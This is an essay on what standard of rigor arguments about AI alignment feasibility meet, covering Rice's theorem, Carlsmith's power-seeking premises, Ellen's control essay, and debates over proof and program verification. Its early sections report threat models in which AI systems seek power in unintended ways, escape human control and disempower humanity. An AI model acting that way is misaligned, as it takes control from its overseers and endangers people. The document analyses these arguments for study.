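# What standard of rigor arguments about AI safety should be held to

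## What it means for an argument to be rigorous

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether anyone can keep very capable AI systems under control, and about what sort of argument could settle the question. Some publish theorems, some publish numbered premises with a probability for each, and some write forum essays or long reports on a single system. Readers call part of this work rigorous and dismiss the rest, often without agreeing on what "rigorous" means.

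Much of the dispute concerns *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or at least not act against their intentions in harmful ways. *Alignment feasibility* is the question of whether anyone can do this for AI systems much more capable than people. The three arguments below all bear on that question, but a reader would need a different method to judge each one.

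### Three specimens

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem, published in 1953, to AI safety. The theorem covers every property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Gumbau Mezquita treats an AI system as a program and safe behavior as a set P of computable functions. As long as at least one computable function is in P and at least one is not, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes is in P. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can build a universal verifier of alignment, and that an AI system cannot be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe.

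The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, proves nothing. He sets out six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve.
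2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
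6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each claim a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and arrives at about a 5% chance that all of them are true. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

The third example is Remmelt Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Ellen suggests that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be the perpetual motion machine of our time. He defines AGI as machinery that learns and can maintain and reproduce its own parts without human help. These parts need very different conditions from human bodies. Over time, he argues, parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help maintain them will persist and multiply, and no control system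 could detect and correct all of these effects. The environment would therefore gradually become unlivable for people.

### Basic terms

A deductive argument is *valid* if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unsound because the premises are false. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a hole in a proof that alignment is impossible does not show that alignment is possible.

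Mathematicians normally write *informal proofs*, which are meant to convince a trained reader and leave many small steps for that reader to fill in. They are written in ordinary language and symbols. A *formal proof* is a chain of steps in a fixed symbolic language, and a machine can check each step against stated rules. The definition goes back about a century to David Hilbert. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates it as a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ".

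Proofs in this style have so many steps that hardly anyone writes them by hand. People instead use *proof assistants*, programs such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle for writing and checking formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs. *Formalization* means restating an informal claim or argument in a precise language. It comes in degrees, from Carlsmith's numbered premises to mathematics to machine-checkable code.

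A formal proof of a theorem does not show that every informal argument for that theorem is valid. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) illustrates this with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime number, a true theorem that has formal proofs in all the major proof assistants. The faulty proof assumes that N is the largest prime, multiplies together all the numbers up to N, and adds one. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the result is supposedly a prime larger than N, which is a contradiction. But a number can have no divisors from 2 to N and still not be prime. When N = 5, the result is 121, which equals 11 × 11.

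*Program verification* applies proof to software. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or system is supposed to do, and to verify a program is to prove that it meets its specification. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* does this in Rocq for a program that puts a list of numbers in order. The program sets the first number aside, sorts the remaining ones in the same way, and then inserts the number it set aside at its proper place. The specification has two parts:

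> For every list l, the output sort(l) is a rearrangement of l, and no number in sort(l) is larger than the next one.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. Inserting a number at its place in an ordered list gives another ordered list, without losing or duplicating anything. So if the program works for lists of a given length, it also works for lists one item longer. Tests could confirm that the program turns 3, 1, 4 into 1, 3, 4, and could check a million other lists, but the theorem covers every list.

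A proof that a program meets its specification covers nothing that the specification leaves out, such as how long the program takes to run. If the specification for the sorting program had not required the output to be a rearrangement of the input, a program that always returned the empty list would have met it too. The chapter comes with a warning to students that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". The difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted is called the *specification gap*. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a theorem about a sorting program that establishes only that the program finishes successfully and that its output is as long as its input, not that the output is sorted.

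### Four meanings of rigor

People who call an argument rigorous can mean any of four things: that every step follows, that every term is defined, that others can check it, or that its premises are true. An argument can have any one of these properties without the others.

Most mathematicians would first say that in a rigorous argument, every step follows from what came before. Saunders Mac Lane gave a strict version of this in 1986, in which a proof is rigorous if it has been, or could be, written out as inferences from the standard axioms of set theory by stated rules. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, objects that this standard is too high, since proofs in ordinary mathematics look very little like such derivations. Outside mathematics, the requirement that every step follow can be easy to meet, because validity depends only on an argument's form. For example, one could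 argue that every truly general intelligence is open-ended, that nothing open-ended is controllable, and that therefore no truly general intelligence is controllable. The conclusion follows whatever these terms mean, but because the argument doesn't define them, a reader cannot look for a counterexample and has no reason to believe the premises.

The algebraic geometer Yuri Manin, quoted at length in Weatherall and Wolfson's *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2024), thought definitions matter more than steps. He held that mathematicians worry more when they cannot tell what an author wants to say than when they cannot quite see whether it is correct. Ellen's *The Control Problem* develops its definitions much further than the rest of its argument. Ellen devotes long passages to "control", "general AI" and "stay safe", and warns against slipping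 from one meaning of a term to another, but leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity. Readers get a summary of the steps but no derivation they could test line by line, and the physical premises remain open to dispute.

What it takes to check an argument depends on whether the checker is a trained reader or a machine. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics because no mathematician can personally verify every result, and says the proof assistant Lean takes over part of the work. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. Computer scientists have argued over the same point since 1979, when Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis opposed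 program verification on the ground that people come to trust proofs through a social process of reading and criticism. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), De Millo and Lipton use the same thesis to argue against proofs written by AI.

Carlsmith's argument is easy to check in parts, but it is less rigorous in three other ways. A critic can pick out the claim that seems wrong, change its probability and see how the overall probability changes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses this structure, matching Carlsmith's premises to claims that it can compare with evidence. Yet Carlsmith admits that several of his concepts are imprecise and might mislead. The deduction is almost trivial, since anyone who accepts all six claims has already accepted the catastrophe, and the support for each claim is judgment. His first estimate also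 gave only about a 5% chance that all six claims were true.

A scientist or engineer is likely to ask whether an argument's premises are true of the world. When the argument rests on a formal result, this is a question of *relevance*, meaning whether the result's assumptions hold closely enough for the systems that the conclusion is about. *Formalizing all indexed mathematics as a benchmark for general reasoning* (2026) is otherwise enthusiastic about machine-checked mathematics, but concedes that applied mathematics does not always guarantee truth or practical relevance, and that other sciences need empirical evidence. The conclusion must also follow from the premises. In *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, Ellen (2025) collects rough paraphrases of arguments people give for the feasibility of alignment. One is that large language models appear to do a lot of what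 we want, so AGI could too. The premise is fair, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The argument also leaves "what we want" undefined and gives no intermediate reasoning to check.

Machine-checked mathematics usually has the first three qualities, which makes it easy to assume the fourth. DeDeo and Duede recount an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof software Isabelle. No number satisfied the definition of "prime" it used. The steps were valid and Isabelle accepted the proof, even though it applied to no numbers.

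The disagreement over Rice's theorem is also about relevance. Both sides accept the theorem, so checking its proof again would not bring them closer. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They argue that engineers do not have to certify arbitrary programs and could instead build systems from parts already proved to behave as required. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one fixed system does not extend to whatever that system becomes when it modifies its own code.

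Some mathematicians want more from an argument than the four meanings of rigor cover. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), asks whether a fully verified proof of P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, would satisfy readers who could not understand it. An argument can also be useful even if it is wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson point to Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895, which founded algebraic topology, now a major branch of mathematics, despite being full of errors. This is a reason to keep reading flawed arguments about AI, though not to believe their conclusions.

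### Why AI safety makes the question hard

In mathematics and software, people can usually examine the thing an argument is about, for example by factoring 121 or running a sorting program. Arguments about whether alignment is feasible concern systems much more capable than people, which do not exist yet. Premises about these systems have to come from present-day AI, humans and other animals, or general theory, and it is seldom clear how much carries over. Carlsmith grants that thinking about events decades away is famously hard, but he argues that people can do better than plain agnosticism, and that their actions will amount to bets about the future whether or not they make forecasts.

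Experiments would normally settle some of this. Ellen observes that we could test directly whether AGI would stay safe by building it and watching whether people die, but that nobody would get a second try. This is much less of a problem for the steps leading to that outcome. Researchers can study in weaker systems, at modest risk, whether an AI makes plans or seeks power that nobody intended. But they cannot confirm that the results still hold for a system strong enough to defeat the researchers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy complains that the whole field assumes the control problem is solvable, although no one has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that it is. Whether the optimists or the pessimists should have to prove their case first depends partly on how much harm an error would do.

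The people who judge these arguments also come from fields with different habits. A mathematician refereeing a paper must decide whether an informal proof has enough detail, which Fortnow calls a subjective decision. The referee also assumes that the objects in the proof are the intended ones. Specialists in program verification distrust testing because test cases can typically show that bugs are present but not that they are absent (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*). Machine-learning researchers rely more on experiments than on proofs, and philosophers tend to look for counterexamples.

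These habits conflict in the comments on *The Control Problem*. One reader says the essay seemed to promise logical necessity but gives only a plausible scenario. As a counterexample, the reader asks why people who can toilet train infants could not also teach a machine civilization to leave the Earth alone. Ellen, who thinks he has already outlined a proof, answers that counterexamples from everyday life miss essential parts of the argument, and asks for the premises to be checked one at a time. He compares the reader to a colleague who erases a mathematician's axioms from the chalkboard and writes in others.

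## Whether proofs earn trust through people or through logic

In the 1970s, many computer scientists hoped that program verification would make software dependable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that this would fail. They did not accuse the verifiers of bad logic. They thought the verifiers had misunderstood why anyone believes a mathematical proof. Their argument goes as follows:

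1. A mathematical proof is a message from one mathematician to others, and on its own it does little to make a theorem believable.
2. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by retelling its proof, generalizing it, using it and connecting it to other results.
3. Verifications of real programs are too long and too shallow for anyone to read, so nobody will do any of this with them.
4. Program verifications therefore cannot earn belief.

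DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had presented an earlier version under the same title at a conference in January 1977. That version was more hopeful and ended by suggesting ways to make verification more like real mathematics. By 1979 they wrote that no comparable social process could take place among program verifiers.

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues observe that a mathematician with a new proof looks for a colleague and a blackboard. If friends find the proof dull or unconvincing, the mathematician reconsiders it. If they like it, the mathematician writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal, where referees read it. After publication a wider audience reads it, and later the reviewing journals assess it more calmly. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and De Millo and colleagues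 think that only a tiny fraction of these ever convince a sizable group.

Readers who believe a proof restate it in their own terms and often find new proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty. If someone proves a more general theorem and others come to believe it, the original looks more plausible. A theorem also gains credibility when it serves as a step in other proofs without causing contradictions, or when engineers rely on it to build bridges that stand.

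Connections to other fields also help a proof earn trust. In the early 1960s Paul Cohen used a new technique called forcing to prove a theorem in set theory, and very few logicians understood it at first. Others then translated forcing into algebra, tied it to more familiar ideas in logic and found new uses for it. DeMillo and colleagues reported that by 1977, half the papers in a random sample from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* made essential use of forcing.

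De Millo and colleagues draw much of their evidence from stories about errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in the proof in 1890. De Millo and colleagues conclude that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. But the story also shows that readers accepted a flawed proof of a famous conjecture for eleven years.

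Their other main example is a dispute in topology. An American team and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that topologists use to tell shapes apart. Both proofs depended on long calculations. The teams exchanged proofs, and each was motivated to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third team then produced a new proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese team reconsidered its own. The experience unsettled one of the Americans so much that he gave up mathematics.

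De Millo and colleagues take this to show that a proof alone does little to raise confidence in its theorem. But the social process also worked poorly here. Expert readers knew that one of the two proofs was wrong and had a strong motive to find the error, but they could not find it. People eventually accepted the result that had two proofs instead of one. If anyone had managed to write out both proofs in full formal detail, a machine could have located the bad step.

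Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, objected in 1979 to the idea that a community decides whether a theorem is true. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) quotes his reply that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a "general election" should not settle which. De Millo and colleagues could agree, since they say that mathematicians who accept a theorem take it to be true in the classical sense, meaning that a formal proof of it could in principle exist. Their claim is about how people find out whether a theorem is true. Lamport's objection does limit what follows from that claim. Agreement among mathematicians is only evidence that a theorem is true, and the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree.

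Lamport explains in a later note that his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) was actually a complaint about the Association for Computing Machinery, which published the journal and was willing to print algorithms without any argument that they worked. He wanted the association to change that policy, and suggested ironically that De Millo and colleagues had persuaded it of their view. The journal printed the letter as a rebuttal to their paper. Lamport credits the paper with some excellent observations, but objects that it compared a reasonable kind of engineering, which ignored verification, with an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters defended, though he adds that there were quite a few of them.

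### Verifications that nobody reads

According to De Millo and colleagues, nobody would ever sketch a program verification on a napkin. Most of it is long chains of substitutions that a reader could check with simple algebra. As an example, they print one condition from the verification of a fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing algorithm. The condition fills more than a dozen lines of dense notation. One group had proposed having teams of "grunt mathematicians" check such conditions. In the 1977 version of their paper, De Millo and colleagues say this proposal shows exactly why verification must fail.

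De Millo, Lipton and Perlis do not think automatic verification would give people good reason to trust a program. They imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED." Nobody will read the 20,000 lines, so anyone who believes the message takes it on blind faith. Even if the message is correct, the programmer does not know the limits within which the program will work, or what happens beyond them.

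The 1977 version also has a story about what happens to a proof that people do not understand. Jim Morris helped invent a fast algorithm for searching text, proved it correct, and built it into a text editor at Berkeley. A system programmer who did not understand the algorithm later replaced it with a much slower one.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, replied to the 1977 version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs are unconvincing. But he thought the paper assumed its own conclusion, because it described verifications as so long, ugly and boring that nobody would want to discuss them, and then concluded that nobody discussed them. Its example implied about 66 lines of proof for every line of program, which Dijkstra considered a caricature. He said researchers in the field exchanged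 proofs all the time, and that finding short ones was part of a mathematician's job. He also rejected the contrast between "formal" and "understandable", because in his experience a good formal treatment was the most concise way to convey an argument.

The claim that nobody would read verifications had little evidence behind it. *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, lists only informal arguments from experience and one short example as evidence for it. Dijkstra's reply works well for small programs, and De Millo and colleagues conceded in 1979 that people do read and discuss verifications of small algorithms. His reply works less well for large programs, where even a tasteful proof may be far too long to read.

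W. D. Maurer, who also replied in 1979, addressed the problem of long proofs by comparing verifiers to compilers. A compiler is a program that translates code from a language people can read into machine code. Nobody reads the machine code, because people trust the compiler. Maurer hoped that they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

If Maurer is right, people can have good reason to believe a verification that nobody has read. A compiler translates many programs, so many people can notice its mistakes, and the confidence it earns carries over to each new program. A proof checker can build a similar record, though it can have bugs too. The social process then applies to the checker and no longer has to apply to every proof.

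Asperti and colleagues distinguish between two jobs of a traditional proof, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. They suggest that computers could do the certifying while people do the explaining. On this view, De Millo and colleagues were right that 20,000 lines of verification explain nothing to anybody, but those lines could still certify the result.

Asperti and colleagues also dispute how long formal proofs have to be. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, even if it could assume set theory and elementary analysis. They thought a proof from first principles would be almost inconceivably long. But a proof assistant can check a lemma once and let later proofs cite it, much as mathematicians do, instead of expanding every lemma down to the axioms. By 2009 people had written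 formal proofs of the four-color theorem, the prime number theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, which ran from about 30,000 to 75,000 lines.

Their other disagreement is about simplicity. De Millo and colleagues call it the first filter for any proof, since nobody can study 200,000 theorems a year and people pick the attractive ones. Asperti and colleagues answer that some simple statements have only long proofs. Mathematicians who insisted on elegance would have to give up on such results. One example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, which Thomas Hales proved with heavy use of computer calculation. After three years, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check it with proof assistants.

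De Millo and colleagues compared mathematics to programming by matching a theorem to a specification and a proof to a program. They matched verification only to the imaginary formal proof that mathematicians never write. Asperti and colleagues point out that logicians had already made almost the same analogy exact. Under the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, which William Howard circulated in draft in 1969, a theorem is a type, meaning a description of what a program takes in and gives back. A proof is a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the program has the right type. Lean and Rocq work this way, so people now routinely write the formal proofs that De Millo and colleagues called imaginary.

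### From small algorithms to real systems

Supporters of verification could reply that large systems consist of small algorithms, that people can read and discuss the verification of each one, and that the verification of the whole system is just the sum of these. De Millo and colleagues call this the "only really fetching defense" of verification.

De Millo and colleagues accept what the argument for scaling up verification says about algorithms but reject the rest. By one estimate, more than half the code in a real production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. Other parts are patches that programmers added to fix particular problems. Changing one line can ruin a program, so a verification may not carry over even to a program that differs by one line. This also removes the motive for reading other people's verifications, because they may be of no use for the next program.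 They compare the hope of scaling up to the idea that an hour of minding a sleeping child prepares someone to raise a family of ten.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were too pessimistic about program verification. They wrote in 1979 that nobody had yet verified a single working system, and that for a real-life program the message would never read "VERIFIED." By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could point to correctness proofs for sophisticated hardware components, optimizing compilers and parts of modern operating systems. They also argued that programs are long texts in strictly formal languages, and most of the time they work, so people must already have ways to manage formal texts of that size and could use them for proofs too.

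Asperti and colleagues acknowledged that scale was still a problem, writing that the formal proofs of famous theorems remained negligible in complexity compared with the size of a modern operating system. They also accepted that people develop proofs and programs through a social process, and denied only that formal verification is opposed to it.

The paper still divides readers. Lipton (2019) recalls that Harry Lewis of Harvard planned to include it in a collection of classic computer science papers, and that a colleague of Lewis's wanted it left out as a polemical overreach. That criticism fits the paper's predictions about software better than its description of how mathematicians work, which even its opponents mostly accept.

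The 1979 version adds a warning that would apply even if verification worked. When people feel certain that a structure is provably right, they tend to remove the safeguards they built while they were unsure. If the structure then fails, it fails massively. De Millo and colleagues call this the *Titanic effect*, and say that the severity of a failure is directly proportional to the designer's belief that it cannot happen. They mention Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

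De Millo and colleagues measured neither the severity of failures nor the strength of people's belief in a system, so the proportion between the two is a figure of speech. They also describe no accident that a verified program caused. Dijkstra had already accused them of confusing the love of perfection with the claim of perfection, and a careful verifier could indeed keep every safeguard. But the successes since 1979 do not refute the warning, because they show only that people can verify real systems, and people may still drop their safeguards afterwards.

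A court nearly had to decide what counts as a proof, in a case that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of attempts to prove computer systems correct. In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof of its design. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the technology, sued the ministry in 1991 and disputed that such a proof existed, but the company went out of business before the case came to trial. The disagreement was partly about the word "proof", which some specialists reserved for a complete formal derivation and others were willing to use for a mathematical argument that convinces experts. MacKenzie examines what each group accepts as proof and why.

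### An error that readers missed for years

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, came to distrust the social process because of mistakes in his own work. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he describes an error in a paper he wrote in 1992–93. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999–2000, while giving a series of lectures at which the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

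The error frightened him because he did not think it was an accident. He told the science magazine Nautilus that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. The magazine counts two errors in about 60 papers, which is not a bad record.

Carlos Simpson published a paper that contradicted another of Voevodsky's results, this one published with Mikhail Kapranov. By then Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations. Other researchers had doubts and stopped using the result, but nobody confronted the two men about the contradiction. An outsider who looked for a published refutation or retraction would have had trouble telling that specialists no longer relied on the result. Voevodsky spent much of his later career on computer-checked proof.

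These stories are good evidence against relying on readers alone, though a careful reading did reveal the flaw in the lemma. The seminars had plenty of competent readers, but Deligne checked every step. The lemma's history also shows a weakness in the idea that using a result builds confidence in it, since use tests only the part people rely on. Other mathematicians used the lemma for years without running into a contradiction because what they needed from it was true.

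### When manuscripts outrun readers

Careful reading takes time, and the number of papers is growing faster than the number of people who can read them. arXiv is an online repository where researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that its monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced what it called a stopgap limit of two papers a month per submitter, with no more than three active at a time.

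Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames the backlog on a relatively small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers. Gault (2026) quotes him as saying that these take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. The moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper meets arXiv's standards and is of scholarly interest, but they do not referee proofs. The backlog has therefore appeared at one of the quickest stages of checking, and reading a single proof the way Deligne did takes far longer.

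Boboris explains that before AI, practical limits kept anyone from producing papers too quickly. De Millo and colleagues took this for granted. In their account, a mathematician tries out an idea on friends before going to the trouble of writing it up, which removes many bad proofs before a referee sees them. An author who can get a finished manuscript from an AI system in an afternoon has less reason to ask anyone first.

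The cap has not brought the total down. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October. A limit on each person does not stop more people from submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that human bandwidth now decides how much science enters the record each month, rather than the amount of science being done. But if De Millo and colleagues are right, a paper that nobody has read has not yet earned any belief, and posting it sooner would only make it wait for readers instead of moderators.

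Readers who don't have time to read papers closely have to choose them some other way, and the easiest is by author. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, does this openly. Its 2027 meeting allows 20 papers per author, but only one from authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Such rules save time, but they favor the trusted authors whose technical arguments, in Voevodsky's experience, people hardly ever check.

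Arguments about AI risk are especially exposed to this problem because many are position papers. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting position papers and review articles in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, and gave low-effort AI-written articles as a reason. Proof assistants can do little here, because a position paper usually has no formal proof to check.

### Conditions for reliable social checking

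The cases above suggest that checking by other people is most reliable when:

1. The claim is definite enough that people can tell when another result contradicts it, as the two topology teams could.
2. Competent readers go through the individual steps, whatever the author's reputation.
3. Some of these readers want the argument to be wrong, or at least would gain from finding an error.
4. Different people reach the same conclusion by independent routes, so that one mistake cannot bring down all of them.
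5. People use the result for something that would visibly fail if the result were false, and they use the whole of it.
6. Readers who find an error say so in public, and authors withdraw or repair the claim.
7. There are few enough manuscripts for the available readers to do all this.

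## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves open

A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it and however many other manuscripts are waiting. But all that a proof assistant establishes is that one statement, in its own formal language, follows from its axioms and definitions. People usually want to conclude something further, for example that a program is safe to run or that a famous conjecture is true. They can go wrong in four places:

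1. The formal statement may differ from what people wanted to prove.
2. The proof is about a mathematical model, and the physical machine may behave differently.
3. The verified program may depend on other software that nobody has verified.
4. The proof checker may have a bug that lets it accept a false statement.

### Getting from a wish to a specification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out in 1979 that what people want from a program starts out informal, while the specification used to verify it is formal. The step from one to the other must be informal, so no proof can cover it. A team could write a second, more abstract specification and prove that the first one satisfies it, but somebody would still have to judge whether the second one matches what people want.

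A developer with ten years' experience of statistical and economic software wrote in November 1979, in the same letters column as Lamport's *Letter to the Editor*, that they could not recall a single case in which a proof of a program's correctness would have been useful. One person's recollection is weak evidence that proofs are useless, but the letter also divides software errors into two main kinds: bugs, where the program fails to carry out its specification, and mistakes in the specification itself. A correctness proof can rule out only the bugs, so a verified program can still disappoint its users if its specification is wrong.

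In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system. A program is correct if it carries out the intended algorithm when it runs on a given machine. A computer system is correct if it does the job people need done in the real world, which also depends on its surroundings and its users. Barwise observed that many "bugs" in widely used programs occur because the designers failed to anticipate a situation the program would meet or a way people would use it, not because of programming errors.

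Proving that a whole system is correct would require a mathematical model of its users. The model might have to include what they believe about the program, what they are likely to want, and whether they can use a mouse quickly and accurately. Barwise thought that modeling the computer, or even the solar system, was easy by comparison. He thought these problems were especially severe in applications such as air traffic control, where unexpected situations are always possible and people may not get a chance to correct the model.

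Barwise also warned that translating an English description into formal notation can introduce errors. He advised people to describe an algorithm in the ordinary language of mathematicians, and saw no compelling reason to use a formal language except to let a computer generate or check the proof. Computer checking is now a main reason people write formal specifications, so they can't avoid the translation, but they can keep an informal description next to the formal one and compare the two.

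### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

Barwise was writing about a quarrel that the philosopher James Fetzer had started a year earlier with *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Fetzer argued that the notion of program verification rests on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program, in Fetzer's sense, runs on a physical machine and causes things to happen. People learn how physical things behave from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

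Three of his critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, summarized the argument roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
3. People have little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee reliability when no guarantee is available.

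Fetzer called this summary perfectly reasonable, as long as readers took the first step as a description of what supporters of verification believed. Whether they did was disputed. Fetzer's main example was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted this sentence, as the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter that Barwise printed in 1990. Dudley added that when Hoare wrote elsewhere that computers are mathematical machines, he immediately conceded that all the evidence was against such principles.

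Ten researchers in the field, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They denied that verification aimed at an absolute guarantee and accused Fetzer of attacking a parody. They pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware, and blamed the journal's editors for publishing an article they considered dangerous. Fetzer answered that compilers, operating systems and chips are also physical, so his objection applied to them. He also denied having called verification useless. His point, he wrote, was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. This claim is milder than the third step of the summary he had accepted.

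Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if engineers analyze the hardware down to its logic gates, the only gap left between proof and machine is the difference between a physical AND gate and the mathematical function it computes. They considered that difference small, and said that anyone who thinks it fatal would also have to reject mathematical models in physics. They described verification as a science that aims at highly accurate predictions rather than certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the editor invited to put the dispute in perspective, thought that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with people's reasons for believing that it does. In their view, a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of errors are impossible.

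Barwise gave the most convincing answer. Fetzer was right about the limits of program verification, but all applied mathematics has the same limits. Whenever people apply mathematics to the physical world, they rely on a model, and usually no proof can show that the model fits. They judge the fit by understanding the thing they are modeling and by testing predictions. Dudley's letter gives the example of a satellite, whose orbit someone might predict very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most because people design computers and understand them fairly well.

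Barwise called the underlying mistake the *fallacy of identification*, which means treating a mathematical model as the thing it models. Verifiers sometimes commit it when they prove a theorem about a model of a computer and then treat it as a theorem about the computer itself. Barwise accused Fetzer of equating formal proofs with mathematicians' proofs in the same way, because a formal proof is only a model of the proofs that mathematicians had been writing since ancient Greece. For example, mathematicians often prove one case and remark that the others follow by symmetry, and Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for that.

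Some later critics have a much simpler refutation of Fetzer's claim that nobody can verify a real program, but it doesn't affect his point about guaranteed performance. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including programs that run on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. But a specification that every program meets gives no reason to trust any of them.

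Engineers who verify the design of a secure system usually assume that nobody can break its encryption. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) says that they need to deal with every such assumption somehow, though not necessarily by formal proof. A proof is useful here because engineers have to state their assumptions to write it, and other people can then test those assumptions.

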